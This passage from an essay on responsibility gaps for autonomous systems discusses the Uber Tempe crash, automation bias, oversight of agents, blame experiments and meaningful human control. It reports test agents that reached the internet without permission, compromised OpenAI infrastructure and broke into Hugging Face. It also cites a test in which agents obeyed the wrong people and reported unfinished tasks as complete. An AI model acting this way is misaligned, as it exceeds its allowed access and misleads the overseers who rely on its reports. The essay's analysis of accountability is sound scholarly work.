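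The warnings are harder to explain away. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists them by date. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that an agent had reached the internet without permission, but did not shut anything down. In late June, staff investigated a security alert and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had compromised part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began three days later.

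Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the incident was not an unforeseeable escape. If general foresight is enough for blame, the warnings strongly support this conclusion, because people at OpenAI had already seen agents get past the restrictions. It is less clear who should have acted. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July alert did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. This may excuse them, but then we should ask why nobody had told them.

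Toner writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, which looks like an accusation, and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one, which looks like an excuse. The excuse is weaker than it sounds. A zookeeper who knows that none of his cages will hold a tiger can't excuse its escape by saying that nobody knows how to build a better cage, because he could have decided not to keep a tiger. OpenAI could answer that someone has to test dangerous abilities to guard against them. That is a good reason to run such tests, but not to restart one two days after a serious alert.

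Putting the humans back can mislead us too. Nguyen and colleagues write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". This is true in a sense, but it is equally true of accidents nobody could reasonably have prevented. A headline such as "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face" would be unfair, because it suggests somebody decided to do it. If people at OpenAI are to blame, it is probably for carelessness. To judge that, we would need to know who had the authority to stop the test and what they knew at the time.

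Later events support Johnson's view that accountability depends on rules that people choose. OpenAI publicly connected its models to the break-in on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Arnold and Llerena think the company may have had no legal duty to disclose the connection. The relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require reports of incidents that cause injury, death or enormous damage, and the break-in caused none of these. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries.

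Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin by asking why the models behaved as they did may end up building the company's defence for it. Arnold and Llerena propose asking instead about the company, including how long it took to detect and stop the break-in, and whether similar earlier incidents should have made it aware of the risk. The warnings in May, June and early July largely answer that last question.

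## When a person supervises the machine

One obvious response to the responsibility gap is to have a person supervise the machine, either in or on the loop. This closes the gap only if the supervisor could have prevented the harm and should have realised that she needed to. Being close to the harm is not enough reason to blame her.

### What a supervisor needs

The control and knowledge conditions apply to supervisors as they do to everyone else. Devitt (2022), who writes about military AI, says that an operator is blameworthy only if she understands her situation, is able to intervene, and is free to make her own decision. In practice this comes to four requirements. Take the clerk who watches a program pay refunds to a shop's customers:

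- She needs *awareness* of what the program is doing. If her screen shows only a refund number and a button, she can't tell an honest customer from a fraud.
- She needs enough *time* to look at a refund and make up her mind before the money goes out.
- She needs the *power to intervene*. The stop button has to work, and her manager mustn't punish her for pressing it.
- She needs *grounds for doubting the machine*, some sign that this refund might be wrong.

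The last requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose the program makes ten mistakes in 10,000 refunds. A careful clerk catches nine of them, but she also objects to 1% of the correct refunds, or about 100, so roughly eleven in twelve of her objections are wrong. She will soon learn to trust the program more than herself, and it is hard to call her irresponsible for doing so.

Whether she should object anyway depends on how much harm a second look would do. Delaying a refund by a day does very little, so she should object even when she is probably mistaken. The radiologist who deferred to a program about a tumour had a harder choice, because acting on his doubts would have meant a biopsy for a patient who was probably healthy.

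A supervisor who doesn't meet one of these requirements can still be to blame if that is her own fault. Devitt makes an exception for people who kept themselves from being properly informed. A clerk who approves refunds without reading them can't excuse herself by saying she didn't notice the fraud. Her responsibility is derivative, like that of the gym employee who threw away the treadmill's instructions.

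Employers can also meet the requirements only on paper. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes how rules about oversight turn into prompts that operators have to confirm. Operators remain formally responsible but may no longer have a practical way to interrupt or disagree. Software also filters and ranks what they see. A rescuer who supervises a swarm of drones after a flood may never look at a particular house because the software ranked it as probably empty.

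### Why watching is hard

People often supervise machines badly even when they have everything they need. One reason is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it properly. Another is that attention fades over time. Devitt traces this finding to British naval radar operators, who missed more and more signals as their watches went on.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), summarises research on "automation complacency", or poor monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and plane crashes, and the NTSB found it when a passenger ship ran aground. Complacency increases as machines become more reliable, because people who rarely see a failure stop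 looking for one. This makes it harder to rely on a human to catch a reliable machine's failures.

Devitt expects language models to make automation bias worse. These models produce explanations in clear, fluent prose, and people are more easily influenced by information they find easy to process, whatever the system's limitations. An officer who reads a confident paragraph about why a building is a barracks may not ask what the paragraph left out.

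These findings should affect how much we blame supervisors. If almost everybody's attention drifts after half an hour, a guard whose attention drifts after forty minutes has a fairly good excuse, and we should ask why her employer gave her a four-hour shift. But a wandering mind is different from a decision to do something else. Both played a part in the best-known death involving a supervised machine.

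### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was alone in the car, behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes.

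The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the driver:

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver | Uber's earlier choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Is travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone | Uber had cut the crew from two people to one |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Is looking down | The software did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk |
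| 5.2 to 2.5 | The label changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Is looking down | With each new label, the software discarded the record of where she had been |
| 1.5 | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her | Is looking down | |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible, and the software registers an emergency | Is looking down | The software then held off braking for one second, without alerting the driver |
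| About 1 | Has not begun emergency braking | Looks up | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road | The software did not brake hard if braking could only soften a crash; Volvo's own emergency braking was off |
| 0.02 | Is travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left | |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The safety driver had spent about a third of the drive looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

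Uber had reasons for most of the choices in the last column. It delayed emergency braking because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. It switched off Volvo's system because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In the autumn of 2017, after a new tablet made it easier to take notes, Uber removed the second crew member so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two crew members per car.

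With each of these choices, Uber relied on the driver to make up for a missing safeguard. By March 2018, she was almost the only protection left, and Uber did little to check that she was doing her job. Managers rarely watched the videos of drivers, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever watched hers. When managers did look, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber therefore had good reason to expect that a driver would sometimes be looking at a phone when the car failed.

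Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so its results may be too favourable. After the crash, Uber got the two braking systems to work together, put a second person back in each car, and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds. Hindsight makes it easier to see which precautions mattered, but these were clearly possible.

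### Who was to blame in Tempe

Vasquez meets three of the four requirements. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and she would have had enough time to use them if she had been watching. A person in the road is a strong reason to doubt that the car should keep going, and Uber's driver training had covered jaywalking. She did not meet the fourth requirement, awareness, because she was looking at a phone. She is therefore to blame, at least for serious carelessness.

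The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. These findings do not rank who was most to blame, because the NTSB looks for causes in order to prevent future accidents and does not assign fault or blame.

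Houck, in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family and that Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had already declined to charge Uber.

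Vasquez's lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting only one person in each car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Both sides can be right, because Uber and Vasquez were both careless, and blaming one doesn't require blaming the other any less.

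The judge accepted a plea agreement, so no trial determined how much of the responsibility was Vasquez's. Devitt writes that the judge found Vasquez solely liable and entirely blameworthy, but the source she cites dates from 2019, the year before prosecutors charged Vasquez.

### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of an Air France airliner in 2009, and how the media covered them. She found that people may wrongly hold a human responsible for what an automated system did when that person had little control over it.

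A moral crumple zone is named after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest operator. This can happen by accident or on purpose. If everyone concludes that a crash was the driver's fault, they have little reason to ask why the software waited a second before braking.

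Vasquez is only a partial example. The legal consequences fit the idea well, since she was convicted of a crime and nobody else at Uber was. But Elish's term is for people with limited control, and Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been watching. She would be a much better example if Uber had told its drivers to relax and wait for the alert. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to do anything useful, so a driver who followed this instruction would still have hit Herzberg. Blaming that driver would be absurd, even though she would have had the same controls as Vasquez.

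This suggests a rough test. If the harm would have happened even if the supervisor had done her job as well as anyone could reasonably expect, she is not to blame for it, and people who blame her are using her as a crumple zone. Deciding what we can reasonably expect is hard. A driver who watched the road for three hours and then lost concentration for three seconds would be a borderline case.

### Good people in bad positions

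Devitt thinks that institutions can create such cases by putting good people in positions where they cannot act well. She starts from Neta Crawford's observation that armies tend to blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill on purpose, or "mad apples", whom war has left unable to make decisions, and so overlook the rules and procedures that make some of the deaths predictable. Devitt adds a third kind, the "cooked apple", a decent and competent soldier whose institution puts him in an impossible position. Other people then blame him unfairly, or he blames himself.

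In a hypothetical case, an analyst approves targets for air strikes. A program proposes a target every 20 seconds, each with a short, confident explanation. He can't see the original images, and his commander wants to know why he is slower than his colleagues. He can reject any target, but he has no way to tell which ones he should. One day he approves a strike on a wedding. It is hard to say what he should have done differently, except perhaps refuse the job. The people who designed the process could have slowed it down or shown him the images.

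Devitt's argument about the institution is convincing in a case like this, but it does not show that institutions always put their operators in impossible positions. Two of her own examples are less clear than the case of the analyst. She says that Uber's expectations of Vasquez were unrealistic, and cites more than 70 years of research on attention. That research shows that Uber should not have expected perfect concentration from someone sitting alone in a car that rarely made mistakes, but it doesn't show that expecting her to keep her eyes off a phone was unrealistic.

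Devitt's other example is the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. She complains that nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But the army punished 12 of the 16 people involved, including a general. The blame therefore reached beyond the people closest to the attack, although punishing a general does not explain why the system failed.

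Devitt proposes finding bad positions before they cause harm by interviewing operators about particular decisions. Researchers would ask operators when they felt free to use their own judgement, when they felt capable of deciding, and when they stopped feeling responsible. If ten analysts all say that they stopped feeling able to refuse at the same step, the army should redesign that step. But the answers can't establish who is responsible because, as Devitt warns, some operators feel too little responsibility for what they do and others feel far too much.

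### Overseeing an agent before it acts

AI agents are even harder to supervise, because they can take many small actions with no natural point for a person to step in. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and turns down unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour. The group head might as well do the work herself if she has to approve each one, but she would miss most of what matters to her if she looked only at monthly totals.

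They propose that she do much of her supervising before the agent starts. She writes down what they call a *normative agenda*, which covers four things:

- the purposes of the work, and which come first when they conflict;
- what the agent may and may not do;
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case;
- the circumstances in which it must stop and ask her.

The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards she reads what it did, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent turned down several meetings in a week, each reasonably, but most were with students, who tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal would have looked wrong if she had been approving them one at a time. When she sees the whole week, she realises that she cares about students more than her instructions suggested, and she adds this to the agenda.

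This also changes what we ask when something goes wrong. If the agent sends an unpublished paper to the wrong person, Baum and colleagues ask whether her agenda protected what someone in her position should protect, and whether she checked the agent's work often enough for the risks involved. They don't ask whether she foresaw that particular message, since she gave up that kind of control when she delegated the work. She has to answer for her agenda and her checks even if she did nothing wrong.

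The same questions apply to Uber. Its engineers decided in advance what counted as an emergency, how the car should respond, and when to alert the driver. Baum and colleagues would call the alert a point at which the machine hands control back to a human. It came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was far too late. We can criticise the engineers' decisions without knowing where Vasquez was looking.

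The proposal works only if the agent follows the agenda, and Baum and colleagues acknowledge that current agents often don't. They cite a live test in which agents obeyed people they shouldn't have and reported unfinished tasks as complete. They conclude that people should not use agents for high-risk work until this improves. That position is consistent, but it makes their account more a standard for future systems than a description of current ones.

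Reading logs is also a kind of monitoring, and attention to it can fade. The head of the research group may check carefully in the first week, find nothing wrong, and be skimming by the tenth. Baum and colleagues require records that a person can read, and reject a system that produces a million justifications nobody has time for. This requirement reduces how much she has to read, but it won't stop her from getting bored. Still, a lapse in checking last week's emails is usually less dangerous than a lapse in supervising a car at 44 mph, because she can catch the problem next week.

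They also claim that their account closes the responsibility gap. It does ensure that somebody has to explain what happened. But if that person wrote a sensible agenda and checked the agent's work properly, and the agent still did something nobody expected, there may be no one to blame.

### Experiments on blame

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how people assign responsibility when humans and machines work together. An early example, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021), reports two online experiments in the United States about bail decisions, using 100 real cases from Florida. In the first, 200 people read about judges who followed the advice of either an AI program or another human judge. In the second, 194 people read about decisions that either an AI program or a human judge made alone. Each participant read eight cases,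 half with an AI and half with a human, and rated how far they agreed with statements about different kinds of responsibility.

Respondents blamed AI programs and humans about equally, and not very much. They were more inclined to say that humans had the task, the authority and the skills to protect defendants or prevent crimes. They agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker, human or machine, should justify the decision.

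The participants were younger, better educated and much more liberal than the US population, and they answered before most people had used a chatbot. The first experiment also included questions about the adviser but none about the judge who accepted the advice, even though the judge is the most interesting person for studying supervision.

*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract, focuses on the supervisor. It reports two experiments with 780 participants, who read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. The system gives a patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it, and the hospital board that commissioned it.

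In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board were much the same whether she was in or on the loop, but clearly different when she was out of it. The difference was largest for the nurse. Ratings of the AI system hardly changed. The participants didn't make the sharp distinction that lawyers and philosophers often make between approving a decision and being able to stop it.

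The second experiment, with 520 people, used the same three arrangements and also varied how well the system was under human control. In the better version, the system responded to the reasons that the relevant people cared about, and somebody understood what it could and couldn't do. In the worse version, neither was true. People blamed the IT staff and the board a little more in the worse version, but there was no detectable difference in how much they blamed the nurse.

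Elish's theory would predict roughly this. If nobody understands a system and it doesn't respond to the right reasons, the nurse is less able to notice a mistake, so she should usually get less blame. The participants saw that the people above her had done something wrong but did not treat this as an excuse for her.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked supervisors about themselves. Their 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble, for example because of bad weather. After each video, they had seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, all six actions were available, or an AI system had blocked some as unsafe and left four, two or one. Participants could also reject every option. In the last round, the drone was going to crash whatever they chose.

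Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to the outcome. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Participants with one action also chose correctly more often and faster, so the arrangement that best protected the drone also left its supervisors feeling least responsible. Ratings of the AI's developer stayed the same. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's rating, which didn't change according to the abstract but differed significantly between the groups with one and six actions according to the results section.

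In the last round, no one could have saved the drone, whether they had six actions or one, yet people with a choice felt more responsible. A choice that makes no difference may therefore be enough to make a supervisor feel responsible. Faas and colleagues worry that designers will exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", such as a button for rejecting the only plan available. But people with more options also made more mistakes in the earlier rounds, so they may have felt more responsible because they remembered crashes that really were their fault.

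### What ordinary judgements can show

These experiments are good evidence about whom people will blame. A hospital that plans to put a nurse in charge of an AI system can expect her to get much of the blame if a patient dies, even if the system was badly designed. It could use this knowledge to protect her or itself. Lawmakers can also learn whether the public is likely to consider a rule unfair, which matters if people are less willing to obey such rules.

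The experiments can't show who deserves the blame. Even if 90% of participants blame a nurse who had no way of knowing that the system was wrong, their agreement doesn't change what she could have known. People may also judge a few sentences about an invented hospital differently from a real death, where they would hear the nurse's side. A supervisor's feeling that she was responsible doesn't prove that she was, either, as the last round of the drone experiment suggests.

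Surveys are more relevant to whether there is a responsibility gap, since Da Silva's definition depends partly on what people firmly intuit. Philosophers have mostly relied on their own intuitions. An experiment can test whether other people share them, but it would have to ask whether *someone* should be responsible, and then check whether people still think so after learning that everyone took proper care. These three studies instead gave participants a list of candidates and asked how responsible each one was, which makes it easy to find somebody to blame.

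## Tracing responsibility to designers, deployers and commanders

Someone who acted earlier may be to blame for a harm even when the person watching the machine could not have prevented it. This is derivative responsibility, the kind the gym employee had for Mary's broken arm because he threw away the treadmill's instructions. Philosophers call the search for it *tracing* because it works back from the harm to an earlier choice.

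### Earlier faults

The usual example of tracing is a drunk driver who hits somebody. He may be too drunk to steer or brake properly, so he lacks control at that moment, but he is still responsible because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that tracing can also clear a driver. If someone secretly drugged his tea, responsibility for the crash traces back to that person.

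An earlier choice makes someone responsible for a harm only if the choice was wrong and the harm is connected to what made it wrong. The driver's decision to buy a car also contributed to the crash, but there was nothing wrong with it. Suppose a man parks illegally, and a falling branch bounces off his car and hits a passer-by. He was at fault, and his car contributed to the injury, but the parking ban wasn't meant to protect people from falling branches.

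People who build and use machines can be at fault at several points. Imagine robots that carry groceries along pavements with nobody steering them:

- The *developer* is at fault if it never tests the robots at dusk, or if it learns that they overlook people lying on the ground and doesn't tell its customers.
- The *deployer*, a supermarket chain, is at fault if it sends the robots past a primary school at home time after the developer warned it to keep them away from crowds of children.
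- The *shift manager* is at fault if she orders the robots out in heavy snow, knowing that snow blinds their sensors. A military commander is in a similar position when she orders an attack in conditions that her weapon can't handle.

A developer's warning shifts responsibility away from the developer only for the dangers it covers. If the developer warned about crowds of children and a robot then runs into a wheelchair, the warning does not excuse the developer.

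Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss how much a user has to check beforehand. Modern airliners have systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to these in an emergency because they have no time to assess them. A pilot is therefore supposed to check before the flight that his equipment will let him do his duty, or have others inspect it. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he could no longer prevent. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person instead. The designers also have a duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult. A supplier that hides its test results from a hospital breaches this duty, and can hardly blame the hospital later for not knowing better.

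Whoever sets up a choice can also be more responsible than the person who makes it. In a well-known philosophical example, a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot all of them if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility for the death to the captain. Managers who give an operator only bad options are in a similar, though milder, position.

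### Harms that are predictable in kind

Matthias could accept all of this but answer that it applies only to careless people. If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, its makers and users may have taken every sensible precaution. The main reply is that people can sometimes predict the kind of harm a machine will cause even when they can't predict the details.

Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann develop this reply in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure a few minutes into a journey, loses control and seriously injures a cyclist. He didn't know he would have a seizure then, and he could do nothing once it started. But he knew it might happen, could weigh the risk against his wish to drive, and decided to drive anyway. Lauwaert and Oimann think few people, if any, would say he was not responsible.

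They conclude that people can be responsible for a process they can't control once it is under way. It is enough that those people helped to cause the harm, made their own decision, and knew or should have known the relevant consequences. The owner of a self-driving car knows that cars hit cyclists, and a commander knows that weapons kill civilians. Not knowing would also be a failure, because people have a duty to consider the dangers of what they use.

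The driver in the example couldn't control the steering wheel during the seizure, but he could control whether he got into the car. The example therefore doesn't quite show that someone can be responsible without control. It is simpler to say that earlier control can be enough, and this is already a good answer to Matthias, who looks for control while the machine is acting.

A more serious problem is that the example depends on how risky it was to drive. Many countries let people with epilepsy drive once they have gone long enough without a seizure. Suppose this driver had his last one ten years ago, takes his medication, and has his doctor's permission to drive, but knows that a small risk remains. If he now has a seizure and injures a cyclist, most of us would feel sorry for both of them and wouldn't blame him. Yet he helped to cause the harm, made his own decision and knew of the risk,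 just as before. Lauwaert and Oimann would say that he is a candidate for punishment, even if nobody punishes him. But it is hard to see why he should be if he did nothing wrong.

They claim only that autonomous machines do not *necessarily* create a responsibility gap, and accept that there may be one when the consequences are unforeseeable. How often that happens depends on how broadly we describe the consequences. Every harm is foreseeable if it is enough to foresee that something might go wrong, but almost none is if we have to foresee the time and place. A reasonable test is whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. An engineer who foresees that a robot might not see a child in poor light can test it in poor light or give it a lamp. If she foresees only that it might do something strange, she can do very little, except perhaps keep it away from people.

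Some machines are so opaque that their users can describe their possible errors only vaguely. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine software that identifies threats for a security service and wrongly flags an unarmed person. If someone has to check the footage before anyone acts, she can spot the mistake and leave the person alone. If the same software is part of a weapon that fires by itself, the mistake may be fatal. The weapon's users may not have known that this particular mistake was possible, in which case they couldn't have restricted the weapon's use to prevent it.

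However, Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous. It can be reasonable to switch on a vacuum cleaner without knowing what it will do next, but the same uncertainty about an armed machine is a very good reason to leave it off.

### A million robot trips

People can foresee a kind of harm quite precisely. Suppose the supermarket's robots make one million trips a year, and thorough testing shows that each trip has a 1 in 500,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody. The expected number of serious injuries is then two a year.

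The chance of *at least one* takes slightly more work. Each trip has a 499,999 in 500,000 chance of causing no serious injury. If the trips don't affect one another, the chance that all one million are safe is this number multiplied by itself a million times, which is about 14%. The chance of at least one serious injury is therefore about 86%:

1 − (1 − 1/500,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.86

Before the year begins, the manager in charge of the robots can expect, with a probability of more than five in six, that they will seriously injure someone that year. She doesn't know who will be injured or what will go wrong, and she would be right to expect no injury on any given trip. But she can't say afterwards that she had no idea someone could be hurt.

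These numbers show that the manager foresaw a risk, but not that she did anything wrong. A city that runs buses also knows that they will injure people. Whether she is at fault depends on what else she could have done. If delivery vans would have caused five serious injuries on the same trips, the robots have made the streets safer. But if a £40 sensor would halve the risk and she decided not to buy it, her decision causes about one extra serious injury a year, and she is clearly to blame.

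We also need to know how the manager responds to injuries. Three or more serious injuries in a year would not show that the tests were wrong, since chance alone would produce that many in about one year out of three. Chance would produce eight or more in only about one year out of 900. A manager who sees eight people seriously injured in a year and changes nothing is ignoring strong evidence that her robots are more dangerous than she thought.

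Now suppose she did everything right. The developer tested the robots thoroughly, she bought the sensor, the robots are safer than vans, and they stay away from schools. One afternoon, low sunlight reflects off a wet shop window just as an old man steps out of the door, and a robot knocks him down and breaks his hip. The manager foresaw this kind of harm, and the injury may even be one of the two she expected. It is still hard to say what she or anybody else did wrong.

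Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, uses "blameless harm" for a tragic accident that the people involved did not intend, could not control, and did not cause through negligence or recklessness. His example is an attentive driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road. Khomkhunsorn concludes that no blame is missing in these cases, because none is warranted.

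The driver didn't expect to hit anybody, while the manager sent out a million trips knowing that they would probably injure someone. The old man might object on the basis of this difference, but it mostly reflects the number of trips. If a million careful drivers each make one trip, the chance that at least one of them hits someone may be just as high, and we don't usually think this makes the unlucky driver guilty.

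### The commander and the risk

The manager's calculation concerns the knowledge condition. Himmelreich tries to show that a commander can meet the control condition too, even if she is out of contact with her weapon when it attacks. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if she gave a certain order and would not happen if she didn't.

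If a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, she controls whether it bombs the compound. But suppose she orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and it destroys one. She didn't control whether it would destroy *that* target, because in a similar situation it might have selected another one or none. She did control whether it might bomb anything, because it would have bombed nothing if she had kept it on the ground. Himmelreich therefore says that she controlled a "probabilistic outcome", roughly the risk of a bombing.

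He compares her to a killer who uses a machine that kills one of two people at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which person dies, because he controls whether one of them dies, and this is enough to make him responsible.

The killer wants somebody to die, whereas the commander doesn't want to bomb soldiers who are surrendering. Himmelreich therefore adds a second example. A mountain rescue commander sends her rangers to save an injured climber, and everyone knows that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. She wanted the opposite, but she still has to answer for her decision to take the risk. Whether she is also to blame depends on factors such as the evidence she had and the duties of her role.

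The rescue shows that Himmelreich's conclusion is modest. If the attempt was sensible, the commander can explain why she ordered it, and she may not be to blame for anything. This doesn't answer Sparrow's question about who could stand trial for a massacre, because nobody is tried for taking a reasonable risk.

Himmelreich's account of control also includes too much. The killer made sure that somebody would die, but the commander's probabilistic outcome is only that her weapon bombs some target or none. A mother who sends her son out for milk has the same kind of control over whether he might rob the shop, since he wouldn't be there if she hadn't sent him. But we don't hold her responsible for a robbery unless she had some reason to expect it. Control over a risk therefore matters only if the harm was foreseeable and not too unlikely. He acknowledges that he hasn't said how unlikely a harm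 can be before it no longer counts.

He argues that commanders can usually foresee mistakes. No soldier or weapon is perfect at recognising legitimate targets, armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and we expect more foresight from people when lives are at stake. This is plausible for a weapon that misidentifies its targets. He thinks it also applies to a weapon that attacks illegitimate targets on purpose, because a commander can foresee a malfunction without knowing what form it will take. But that relies on a description of the harm so vague that the only precaution it suggests is not using the weapon.

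To judge a commander, investigators have to find out what she knew. Filler argues that AI can make this easier because an AI system can record the information it processed and the options it rejected, whereas decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. He treats this record as evidence for holding a commander to account, not as an excuse for her. But the record is mainly evidence about the machine, so investigators would also need the test reports and the briefing she received to find out whether she should have given the order.

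### Delegating a task

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) starts from delegation. One example is a care home that uses robots to help elderly residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists to make the robots safe, and each robot adapts its pressure and speed to the person it helps. One day a resident named Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no obvious reason, this combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

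Porter separates two questions about the people who delegated the task to the robot: whether the harm is *attributable* to them, so that it makes sense to judge them morally for it at all, and whether they are *blameworthy*. Tom's injury is attributable to everyone who took part in the decision to delegate, including people on the ground, such as the home's manager, and those who designed the robot and approved it for this use. They don't need to have controlled or foreseen what the robot did to Tom. Porter regards this as an exception to the control and knowledge conditions.

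Blame requires more, but Porter sets a strict standard. The people who delegated are to blame if they were negligent, if they assessed only the likelihood and severity of harm and left out moral values, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk. The purpose here is good, since the robots help residents and spare the staff heavy, exhausting work. If the home had bought them only to impress visitors, Porter could blame the manager even if the manager had read every safety report.

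This is a useful addition to the supermarket example, where we asked whether the robots were safe enough but not whether anybody needed them. It also explains why Tom's family should take their questions to the manager and the developers, even if none of them was careless. But if everyone took care and the purpose was good enough, the injury is attributable to several people without any of them being to blame.

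Another of Porter's examples involves a missile that finds and destroys a terrorist group's munitions factory, as the army intended. Debris then contaminates the only source of clean water for a village at the foot of the mountain, endangering a hundred people. The missile's autonomy seems to make little difference, because an ordinary bomb could have polluted the water too. In either case, somebody should have checked who lived downstream.

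### Meaningful human control

People usually start tracing responsibility after somebody gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want engineers and institutions to prepare for this by designing systems whose actions can always be traced to a suitable person. They call this standard *meaningful human control*. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and many governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was.

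Their definition builds on Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which says that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. When someone acts by using a machine, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of this process. They then turn each half of the account into a necessary condition:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, such as those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
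- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person is in a position to understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

A program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies illustrates what tracking rules out. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognises enemy soldiers by their uniforms could perform very well but fail when a soldier surrendered, because the uniform would be the same.

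The "system" includes people and rules as well as the machine, so a person can supply judgement that the software lacks. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain that nobody needs to program moral values into the machine.

We can apply both conditions to the grocery robots when they cross roads. In one version, a remote operator has to approve every crossing. She has two seconds to decide, and her screen shows only whether the software classifies the road as clear. The software doesn't recognise wheelchairs. The engineers know this but assume the operator will notice anyone in a wheelchair, while the operator assumes the software detects everyone.

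In the other version, nobody approves the crossings or watches the robots. The robots travel at walking pace in a separate lane behind a barrier, cross only where the city has closed the road to other traffic, and stop for any object. A safety manager planned the route, read the test reports, and knows she will have to answer for any accident.

| | With a human in the loop | With no human in the loop |
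|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Fails, because the robot crosses in the same way whether or not someone in a wheelchair is there | Passes, because the robot stops whenever anyone is in its way |
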